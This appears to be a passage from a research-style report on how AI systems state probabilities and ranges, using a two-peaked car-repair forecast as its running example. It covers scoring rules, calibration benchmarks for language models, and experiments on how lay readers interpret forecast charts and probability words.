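For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each week by which the repair time falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score, and lower scores are better. A 2-week repair gives the central interval a score of 10.4 and the bell-curve interval 15.6. A 12-week repair falls half a week outside the central interval, which raises its score to 30.4, while the bell-curve interval stays at 15.6. If the two-peaked forecast is right, the central interval averages about 11.0 and the bell-curve interval 15.6. The formula assumes a single range, so a system can't improve its score by leaving out the gap between the peaks.

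Scores for the whole distribution can. The logarithmic score uses the height of the curve at the true value. At an outcome of 2 weeks, the two-peaked forecast has a density of about 0.48, against 0.07 for the bell curve. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead compares cumulative probabilities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the repair takes at most x weeks, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 before the true time y and 1 from then on. The result is in weeks. For a forecast consisting of one number, it is the distance between that number and the truth, so "5.2 weeks" scores 3.2 when the repair takes 2. Lower is better in every column here:

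| Outcome | Log score, two peaks | Log score, bell curve | CRPS, two peaks | CRPS, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 10 weeks | 1.84 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| 5.2 weeks | 13.4 | 2.30 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| Average, if the two-peaked forecast is right | 1.68 | 2.80 | 2.11 | 2.37 |

The two-peaked forecast does better on average under both scores, but its advantage is much clearer under the logarithmic score. The CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome. When a repair takes 10 weeks, the bell curve gets a slightly better CRPS because the two-peaked forecast puts 60% of its probability about 8 weeks away. The logarithmic score is better for detecting a forecast that puts probability in the gap between the peaks. However, a single 5-week repair would give the two-peaked forecast such a bad logarithmic score that its average would stay poor for a long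 time.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the shape of a forecast rather than ranking it. For each case, the tester computes F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the true one. In the two-peaked forecast, F(y) is 0.30 for a 2-week repair and 0.80 for a 10-week one. Over many repairs, a calibrated forecast produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tester used the bell curve, only about 1% of the values would fall between 0.3 and 0.7, instead of the expected 40%. The histogram would have a gap there because the curve assigns probability to durations at which almost no repairs end.

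### Right on average and wrong for some

Suppose nine repairs in ten are on common cars and the rest are on rare ones. If a system's 95% ranges contain the true repair time for 98% of common cars but only 68% of rare ones, overall coverage is still 95%. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees coverage only on average over all cars. Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar risk in breast cancer diagnosis. The disease is more common in older patients, so the training data may contain few younger ones, and the model may make more errors on them.

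Running the conformal procedure on rare cars alone would fix their coverage, but a 95% range requires at least 19 past repairs of rare cars, and examples are harder to find for rarer groups. The broader requirement that a system be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups is called multicalibration, and it is hard to measure. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated cases with known true probabilities and tested about 50 groups at once. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error, because the measure uses the largest gap found and some gaps always arise by chance.

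A user can't check calibration from one answer. If the repair takes 10 weeks, the 60% was not necessarily wrong, since a calibrated system that says 60% is wrong four times in ten. Even 100 repairs would leave doubt, because if a perfectly calibrated system stated 60% for all of them, the part would be in stock for anywhere between 50 and 70 of them about 97% of the time. The owner has to rely on records that the provider or an outside tester keeps, ideally for cars like hers.

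Testers face a milder form of the same problem, because each real case has only one outcome and its true probability is unknown. *ProbabilityBench* avoids this by using simulations whose true probabilities can be calculated. In one, hidden factors determine whether a company defaults on its debts, and a short memo reveals only some of them. The probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo give the exact chance of default, which is 12.3% in one example. Dai and colleagues then measured how much each model's log loss exceeded that of the true probabilities, which is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Stating 90% when the truth is 60%, for example, gives a divergence of 0.31.

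### How well current models state percentages

Most tests find that models are overconfident, but how much depends heavily on the questions. In a preregistered study published in May 2026, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people.

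One test compared the models' stated confidence with true probabilities from US life tables. The models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. For the 1-year margin, they stated 34.2% on average, but the correct figure was 9.6%.

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some had answers that were impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it answered 55% correctly.

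ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, since its Brier score tied with Claude's to three decimals and their ECEs, 0.086 and 0.069, differed by less than the Gemini model's score varied between runs. The broader point stands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were about equally accurate (71%), but their Brier scores were 0.183 and 0.133. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, which is too little to say how people in general would do.

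Overconfidence was far larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

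| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The percentages still helped to rank the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The selection of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks only problems it rates above 50% will pick many that it has overrated. The study also can't show how the model would have done on problems it rated at 20%.

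*ProbabilityBench*, published by Dai and colleagues in October 2026, compared eight decision models with eight ordinary language models and found that none was best on every task. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in simulated peer review, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in credit risk and in an audit of an AI worker suspected of leaking data. Decision models offered most of the best combinations of price and quality. Giving the models example cases with their outcomes didn't always help. In the peer-review task, 50 examples reduced Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but increased GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

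### How well current models state ranges

The ranges that models state are usually too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had 11 models forecast 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, with 90% intervals, and let them search an archive of older articles. No model's intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with coverage of 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000.

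The shortfall was much greater in another test from April 2026. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for statistics on health, personality and jobs, with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 43% and GPT-5.2 at 20%. The prompt's wording may explain part of the shortfall. The example prompt requests a "95% confidence interval" for a percentage of the population, and a model could reasonably take that to mean the small sampling error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty about the figure.

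Asking a model for a higher probability may not widen its intervals enough either. In October 2025 tests by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained 63% of true values when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%. They propose that a model uses only part of its own distribution and leaves out the tails. This is consistent with how little the coverage changed, but they tested the explanation mainly on small models.

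Conformal correction fixed much of the miscalibration in both studies. Epstein and colleagues reached the intended 99% coverage and cut the average interval score by more than half. Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to the width of each stated range and got close to 95% coverage in most groups of questions. But they calibrated on questions of the same kind as the test questions, and users of a general chatbot may ask questions unlike those used for calibration.

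Forecasting programs built for numerical data do better. Coverage for *t0* (2026), a time-series forecasting model, stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the target at all 11 levels tested. Such programs need a record of past values, which a car owner asking about one repair doesn't have.

### Reasoning and further training

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has an uneven effect. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. But the two groups differed in more than reasoning. Comparing one model at several effort settings isolates the effect of reasoning better, and it shows smaller gains. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

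Qin and Andriushchenko found that more effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across nine reasoning models. The models' intervals grew wider with effort, but coverage did not improve significantly. Web search didn't reliably help either. In a small trial, it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error.

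Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can improve or worsen calibration. The all-or-nothing reward that Puri and colleagues examined gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty. A reward based on a proper score encourages accurate confidence, because a model that has a 60% chance of being right gets the highest reward on average by stating 60%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after it had finished reasoning, with a reward that penalized confident errors. The trained model more often expressed uncertainty when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

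TypeSafe uses a related approach for Jev. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the company aims for answers with a stated probability of 80% to be right 80% of the time. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token probabilities as the reward, so it needed no human labels. Calibration improved on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy.

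Developers have less incentive to improve a model's calibration when public rankings count only right answers. Scale Labs publishes a calibration error for each model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but ranks the models by accuracy.

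## How lay readers interpret charts of uncertain forecasts

Even a well-calibrated forecast can mislead people who misread its chart. Most experiments on how lay people read such charts use forecasts of weather, climate, inflation or sports results, not the output of an AI system. But the same kinds of chart are available for an AI system that forecasts repair times, and the kind used affects whether the owner notices both peaks in the forecast.

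### Six ways to draw the repair forecast

An interval bar is a line or bar along a scale of weeks. For the repair, it would run from 1.1 to 11.5 weeks, the limits of the central 95% interval. Many designers also mark the average, here 5.2 weeks.

A fan chart has shaded bands around a central line that runs into the future, so it suits a series such as monthly inflation better than a single repair. Suppose the workshop forecasts repair times for cars arriving in each of the next three months, and the chance that it has the part stays at 60%. The chart would show months along the bottom and weeks up the side, and its central line could follow the median of about 2.5 weeks. A dark band would cover the middle half of repairs, from 1.9 to 9.7 weeks, and a lighter band would extend to 1.1 and 11.5 weeks. Almost no repairs would end within about two-thirds of the dark band's range, even though the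 whole band looks like the most likely region.

With a density curve, readers would have to compare the area under a tall, narrow peak at 2 weeks with the area under a lower, wider peak at 10 weeks.

A quantile dotplot replaces those areas with dots. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, use 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance, so a reader can find a probability by counting. The repair chart has 12 dots near 2 weeks and 8 near 10. An owner who wants the chance of waiting more than 6 weeks counts the 8 dots and gets 40%.

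Animated sample outcomes, also called hypothetical outcome plots, show one possible result at a time. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) used an eight-second loop of 20 outcomes. In a loop like this, the owner would see a mark jump between the two ends of the scale, landing near 2 weeks in 12 frames and near 10 weeks in the other 8. She would have to keep a rough count in her head.

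The last format draws several forecasts as separate lines. If nine programs each predicted repair times for the coming months, five lines might run near 2 weeks and four near 10 weeks. Readers could easily see the two clusters, but the share of lines in a cluster isn't necessarily the probability of that outcome, because some programs may rely on the same data or be less accurate than others.

### Bands compared with separate lines

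*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments that directly tested whether readers can recognize the shape of a forecast. For the first, the researchers recruited 480 US adults and analysed the answers of 440. Participants saw temperature projections up to 2099 in one of four designs. Two designs had a median line inside a shaded 95% band, and one of them also had a darker 50% band. The third had 22 lines, one for each climate model, and the fourth had nine of those lines, chosen to cover the full range.

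The forecasts came in four shapes. One was the real spread of the 22 climate models. The researchers altered the same data to make the other three, which were a bell curve, an even spread and two clusters. Each participant saw one design and one shape under three emissions scenarios, so about 27 people saw each combination of design and shape.

Participants first chose which of four small charts best matched the whole forecast, or said that none did. They then made a similar choice for the year 2099 alone. On the first task, for all four forecast shapes, people who saw 22 lines did better than people who saw either kind of band. The largest gap was for evenly spread forecasts, where 22 lines raised the estimated chance of a right answer by 64 percentage points compared with the double band. Under the statistical model, there was a 95% probability that the true difference was between 43 and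 81 points (the 95% credible interval).

For the two-peaked forecasts, the results were more mixed:

| Comparison | Whole forecast | Year 2099 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 22 lines against bands | Better | Better, but uncertain |
| 9 lines against bands | Better, but less certain | Slightly worse, but uncertain |
| 22 lines against 9 lines | Better | Better |

For the single year, people who saw nine lines were 2 points less likely to recognize the two peaks than people who saw the double band (interval −22 to 17), and 5 points less likely than those who saw the single band (−22 to 11). These intervals are so wide that nine lines could be noticeably better or worse than a band. With nine lines, each cluster gets only four or five, so it is unsurprising that 22 lines worked better.

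People who saw bands were also more likely to choose the bell shape when it was wrong. This tendency was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons between the double band and the line charts, but in only 6 of 12 for the single band. In the one comparison that went the other way, readers judging the two-peaked forecast for 2099 chose the bell shape 7 percentage points less often with the single band than with nine lines, though the interval again included zero (−26 to 10).

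A bias towards bell curves doesn't fully explain the results, because when the forecasts did follow a bell curve, people who saw bands recognized it less often than people who saw lines. One possible reason is that the answer options for the whole forecast were line charts, so people who had just seen lines could match one picture to another. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For the single year, the options were rows of marks, and 22 lines clearly beat bands in only 3 of 8 comparisons, compared with 8 of 8 for the whole forecast. Picture matching may therefore explain some of the lines' advantage, although a single year may also be harder to read.

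The two peaks in the experiment were also less distinct than those in the repair forecast. The researchers placed the clusters an equal distance above and below the median, so the central line of the band charts ran through the gap between them. If each cluster followed a bell curve, the density in that gap in 2099 was between a quarter and a half of the peak density. The gap in the repair forecast is practically empty, so separate lines might show its two clusters more clearly than they did in the experiment, but a band would still hide the gap.

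### Where readers think the forecast ends

The same participants chose which of two high temperatures was a realistic upper limit. One was at or above the highest forecast, and the other was just below it. People who saw bands chose the lower limit more often in all 16 comparisons, probably because they thought temperatures outside the shading could not happen. A 95% band leaves out the most extreme outcomes by design. An owner who reads the repair interval this way would rule out a 12-week repair, although one repair in 40 takes longer than 11.5 weeks.

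In their second experiment, Zou and colleagues tested whether a chart of nine lines could also show that some forecasts deserve more weight. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from 796. They made lines thicker or less transparent when other forecasts lay close by, but this barely changed how well people recognized the overall shape. Only one of 60 comparisons showed a clear improvement, which is about what chance would produce. In that comparison, the strongest variation in thickness raised correct answers for the two-peaked forecast by 13 points.

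Fading the lines changed what people considered possible. At one level of fading, participants who saw a two-peaked forecast were 23 percentage points less likely to choose the higher limit (interval 4 to 43). Only 2% of all participants said they couldn't see the two faintest lines, so most people who discounted those lines had seen them. Fading could be useful when a forecast is poor. But a designer who fades the 10-week lines in the repair chart because fewer programs predict them may lead the owner to ignore a 40% risk.

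Readers can discount a minority forecast even when the chart doesn't fade it. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, asked people to use several temperature forecasts to decide whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 and failing to send them before a freezing night cost $5,000, so sending them was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. When the forecasts were evenly spaced, participants gave more weight to the worst one than to the best. When most of the forecasts clustered near one end, participants relied mainly on that cluster and sometimes discounted the outlier.

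Counting lines as votes is reasonable if every line is an equally good and independent forecast. But if eight programs assume that the workshop has the part and the ninth has checked the stock list, the ninth line is the one to believe. Sarma and colleagues also tested a display that shows only the outer limits of the forecasts, which prevents readers from counting lines. It also hides any gap in the forecasts between those limits, so it would be a poor choice for the repair.

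### The Bank of England's test of fan charts

In 2024, a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England stop using fan charts for its inflation forecasts. *Anchors aweigh?*, a staff paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues that the Bank published in July 2026, tested whether people understand these charts. The participants were 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff.

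Participants saw forecasts for imaginary economies in six formats. The simplest was a point forecast, a line with no indication of uncertainty. The fan chart had 70% and 90% bands, the range had dotted lines around 99% of outcomes, and the box-and-whisker plot marked 50% and 99%. A fifth chart showed the predictions of nine forecasters as dots. Each dot was one forecaster's best guess, whereas the dots in a quantile dotplot represent equal shares of the probability. The last format looked like a speedometer, with a needle at the most likely value and printed probabilities for ranges of inflation.

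The table shows the estimates for the public. The combined score gives half the weight to finding the most likely value and half to three questions about uncertainty, two of which are in the table.

| Format | Ease of understanding (1–7) | Found most likely value | Knew that nearer outcomes were likelier | Found probability of a range | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 54% | under 1% | 0.61 |
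| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 68% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 60% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Dots for nine forecasters | 4.2 | 78% | 60% | under 1% | 0.59 |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 59% | 42% | 0.66 |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 65% | 42% | 0.73 |

McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart did best overall, because people understood it well and found it fairly easy. The speedometer had a slightly higher combined score, but the difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in the individual results, so the experiment doesn't show that people read one format more accurately than the other. The point forecast and the nine dots scored low on the last question partly because neither chart shows a probability.

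More worryingly, many members of the public read information into these two charts that wasn't there. When asked how much uncertainty the point forecast showed, half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, but the other half thought it showed little. More than three-quarters of the public also gave a specific probability for a range of outcomes when the chart contained no probabilities. Nearly all the experts recognized that the information was missing. An AI system that answers "5.2 weeks" may therefore seem more precise to many users than its designers intended.

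### What happens after a forecast turns out wrong

Users often see a forecast, then its outcome, then another forecast from the same source. McMahon and colleagues studied this sequence in a second experiment. The abstract gives 1,600 participants, but the methods section gives 1,600 observations from people who each completed two rounds, which would be about 800 people.

Each round had four stages:

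1. Participants saw 12 years of past inflation and the central bank's earlier forecasts. They then predicted inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
2. They saw the central bank's new forecast, as either a point forecast or a fan chart, and could revise their own.
3. They learned the actual inflation rate for the first year, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount, and could revise their forecasts for the other two years.
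4. They saw the bank's updated forecast and could revise once more.

At the start, 65% of participants' forecasts for the final year were within half a percentage point of the best available forecast. The bank's forecast raised this share to 90%, but it fell back to 65% after the error in the first year. The updated forecast raised it only to 84%.

At first, people who saw a fan chart made forecasts that were on average 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's than those of people who saw a point forecast. But after an error that moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year, people who had seen a fan chart stayed 0.05 points closer to that forecast. When the error was large and inflation was higher than expected, they stayed 0.25 points closer. McMahon and colleagues compare this to an insurance policy that costs a little in advance and pays out after a large error.

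The value of a fan chart's protection against bad forecast misses depends on how often those misses happen. After errors that moved inflation towards the bank's later forecast, people who had seen a fan chart ended up about 0.03 points further from that forecast. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the fan chart's effect was close to zero. It also made no reliable difference once people had seen the updated forecast.

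In the experiment, staying close to the bank's forecasts counted as good, which was correct because they were the best possible forecasts for the simulated economy. Real forecasters can't guarantee that theirs are the best possible. If an AI system often gave poor repair forecasts, a chart that kept users close to those forecasts after each miss could make them slower to notice that the forecasts were poor.

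Fan charts also led people to give wider ranges for inflation, a benefit that doesn't depend on agreeing with the bank. The researchers asked for ranges that would "almost certainly include the true value", yet between 65% and 75% of the ranges were narrower than the one that held the middle half of past inflation. Fan charts widened people's ranges by about 5% of that range's width, and fans that showed 90% of outcomes widened them by about 10%, but most people still expected far too little variation.

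### Fan charts and forecasts with two peaks

The Bank of England's results favour fan charts, but Zou and colleagues found that their double band, a similar display with a central line, a dark inner band and a lighter outer one, hid the shape of the forecast. The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. McMahon and colleagues compared formats using inflation data generated from random changes with a bell-shaped distribution, which produce forecasts with one peak, and did not ask participants how many peaks there were.

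One of their questions would have a different correct answer for the repair. They counted it as correct to say that outcomes nearer the central forecast are more likely than outcomes further away, which is true when a forecast has one peak in the middle. But in a fan chart of the repair with its central line at 2.5 weeks, 6 weeks is nearer to the line than 10 weeks is, yet much less likely. A reader who had learned to read fan charts well would apply the usual rule and get the wrong answer.

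A fan chart is therefore a reasonable default when a forecast covers several dates and its probability distribution has one peak at each date, especially if the audience already knows the format. Designers should first check whether the outcomes form clusters, because the chart needs to show any clusters separately. The climate experiment suggests that 22 lines do this better than nine.

Neither experiment identifies a best format for every forecast. The climate experiment left out density curves and quantile dotplots, and the Bank's left out those and charts of many separate lines. The Bank's paper also leaves scenario charts for later work, although named scenarios would in principle suit the repair forecast best. To choose between these displays, researchers would need to show similar groups of readers the same two-peaked forecast in each format and test whether they notice the gap, estimate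 the probabilities correctly and make good decisions.

### Counting dots and watching animations

Padilla and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which quantile dotplots and animated outcomes helped people more than intervals or density curves did. With dotplots, people remembered a distribution better and estimated probabilities more consistently. The usual explanation is that people reason more easily about frequencies, such as 8 times out of 20, than about percentages or areas.

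In pilot studies with 601 people for *Croissant Charts* (Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla, 2026), readers of dotplots often said they had counted dots, while readers of density curves often compared heights, widths or slopes. This supports the worry that readers of the repair curve would look at the heights of its peaks and so overrate the short repairs.

In the main experiment, 808 participants looked at two distributions and decided which of two substances was more likely to be present in seawater at or below a certain concentration. Some density curves had equal areas, as is usual, and others were stretched to equal heights to save space. The odds of a right answer were about three and a half times as high with equal areas as with equal heights. The scaling made no clear difference for dotplots, because changing the height of a stack doesn't change the number of dots in it.

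Dotplots gave the best results in most conditions. When one distribution had a standard deviation of 3 and the other 5, the odds of a right answer were about ten times as high with dotplots as with density curves of equal height. But when the standard deviations were 4.5 and 5, the odds with dotplots were about a third of those with the curves. The two sets of dots looked nearly the same, and readers missed the small shifts between them. The croissant chart, a density curve cut into equally likely slices with a dot in each, was meant to avoid this weakness. With 20 slices, it did better than curves of equal height for every pair of distributions, but worse than dotplots in most cases.

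The repair forecast has the same limit. With 20 dots, any chance between 57.5% and 62.5% that the part is in stock produces 12 dots near 2 weeks, so a small change in the evidence wouldn't alter the chart. This rarely matters for a single decision. More seriously, the pilot data suggested that isolated dots at the edges of a dotplot can look like extra peaks. A large gap with 8 dots beyond it should be much harder to misread, but Fygenson and colleagues didn't test this because they used only bell-shaped distributions.

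The evidence for animations is less consistent. Kale and colleagues analysed the answers of 622 people in a task modelled on fantasy sports. Each chart showed the predicted scores of a team with and without a new player, and participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player. The average error was 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots, 12.4 with density curves, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with 95% intervals.

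The poor result for animations is surprising, because viewers could have counted how often the team with the new player came out ahead. But probably few people keep count when a chart changes two and a half times a second. In the repair example, even a viewer who lost count would notice the mark jumping between two places. An animation might therefore show the owner that there are two peaks, but leave them unsure whether long repairs make up 30% or 50% of the total.

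### Estimating a probability and making a decision

An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a good decision. Kale and colleagues also asked participants whether to pay $1 million for the new player, when the team would receive $3.17 million if it won. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so the player was worth buying only if that chance rose by at least 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points, to about 82%.

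When people used charts of predicted scores to decide whether to buy a player, quantile dotplots gave the best estimates but did not always lead to the best decisions. Many people who estimated badly still decided well. When the predicted scores varied little, density curves and dotplots with an added line at the average led to the least biased choices. When the scores varied a lot, density curves and intervals without that line led to the least bias, but people bought the player too readily with every format. On average, they were willing to buy when the chance of winning was about 9.5 percentage points below the level that justified the price.

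The participants' own descriptions suggest why. Of 442 people who gave a usable account of their method, 62% said they had judged how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention how spread out each one was. On charts with a fixed scale, widely spread distributions had to be further apart to represent the same advantage. People who looked only at the distance would therefore have overestimated the player's value.

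Marking the average with a line can encourage this habit. In the experiment, the line had little effect on estimates but made decisions slightly worse in most conditions, by about 2 points of winning probability. All the distributions tested were symmetrical, so the line marked a likely score, but in the repair chart it would fall in the gap between the peaks.

*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's judgements and decisions differ when the information is identical. Across two experiments, 601 participants saw five options, each with a cost, a possible gain and a chart of its chance of success. Half judged which option was best for someone else, such as a team owner, and the rest said which they would choose themselves. The right answer in both cases was the option with the highest expected value.

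The first experiment found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made decisions and people who made judgements, perhaps because many participants got everything right. In the second, harder experiment, people who made decisions were somewhat more accurate. The effects were small and the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so the choices were decisions mainly because they were worded that way. The result is weak evidence that deciding improves accuracy, but it supports Oral and colleagues' advice not to substitute a test of judgement for a test of decisions.

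The car owner can count 8 dots out of 20 and correctly conclude that there is a 40% chance of a long repair. To decide whether to book a hire car, she also needs to know how bad a week without a car would be for her compared with a wasted week of hire. None of the six charts contains that information. A designer who knows that users are booking hire cars could add the expected cost of each booking or the workshop's phone number.

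### Charts people prefer and charts they understand

Both the public and the experts in the Bank of England's study rated the point forecast the easiest format, so designers who chose a chart by asking these participants which was easiest would have picked it. But the point forecast contains no information about uncertainty, and half of the public took it to show little uncertainty. The dots for nine forecasters came third in the public's ratings and last on the combined score.

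The public rated the speedometer lowest for ease but got the highest combined score with it. Experts disliked it even more, rating it 3.4 out of 7 and every other format at least 5.3, yet they understood it almost as well as the fan chart. It may have done well partly because it prints the probabilities, so readers don't have to work them out from a shape. A designer could print the probabilities on a more popular chart too, for example by writing "60%" and "40%" above the two groups of dots in the repair forecast.

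McMahon and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of liking, though the question they describe was about how easy the chart was to understand. Either way, people's impressions of the chart were a poor guide to how much they had learned from it. Ratings still matter, because users may ignore a chart they find unpleasant. But to find out whether a repair chart works, a designer has to ask users a question with a right answer, such as how likely the repair is to take 5 weeks.

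## How lay readers interpret percentages, ranges and words of doubt

Chatbots usually answer in text, so the car's owner might read "the part is probably in stock", "60% confident" or "between 1.1 and 11.5 weeks" instead of seeing a chart with 12 dots near 2 weeks and 8 near 10. People misread words, percentages and ranges in different ways.

### What "likely" and "possible" mean to different people

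When researchers ask people to translate a probability word into a number, the answers vary widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay people. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual readers differ even more than these averages. Official definitions can also be far from everyday use. On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, but lay readers took the word to mean about 10%, at least 100 times the official rate.

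"Possible" is especially ambiguous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites an older synthesis of 20 studies in which some people read the word as almost no chance and others as about 50%. The average, about 37%, falls between the two groups and matches few people's reading. If a repair has a 40% chance of taking 10 weeks and a chatbot calls that "possible", some owners will dismiss the risk and others will treat it as even odds.

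Negative wording can also change the chance that readers infer. In the same human data, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. Suppose one owner reads that the part is "likely to be in stock" and another reads that it is "unlikely to be missing". If the second owner subtracts her reading of "unlikely" from 100%, her estimate of the chance that the part is in stock will on average be 15 percentage points higher than the first owner's.

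Context also changes how people interpret a probability word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the event was more common or, among equally common events, when the consequences were more severe. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers also underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

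The best remedy is to print the number beside the word. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the combined span of the two ranges. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range was 5–20%, would score 10/19, or 53%.

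The ranges people gave for the words matched the official ones by 32% on average when they saw words alone, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. Brackets therefore reduce confusion, but some remains even when readers have the official range in front of them. Brackets also suit most readers' preferences. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

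### What a chatbot means by "likely"

Chatbots may also use probability words differently from people. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to translate 11 such words into numbers. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average.

That test covered isolated words, so it doesn't show how often an answer is right when a chatbot calls it "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, came closer to answering this. They compiled the average values people assign to 115 phrases expressing certainty or doubt, and prompted models to include such phrases in their answers. They then replaced each phrase with its human value and tested whether right answers received higher values than wrong ones. Right answers received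 higher values more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where wrong answers tended to receive the higher values.

Duan and colleagues propose learning a separate dictionary for each model. If a model's answers containing "probably" are right nine times in ten, the dictionary gives "probably" a value near 90%, whatever people mean by it. A program that processes the model's answers can use that value, but a person reading them will still interpret "probably" in her own way unless the program also shows her the number.

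### Doubt expressed in figures and in sentences

Organizations often hesitate to publish uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

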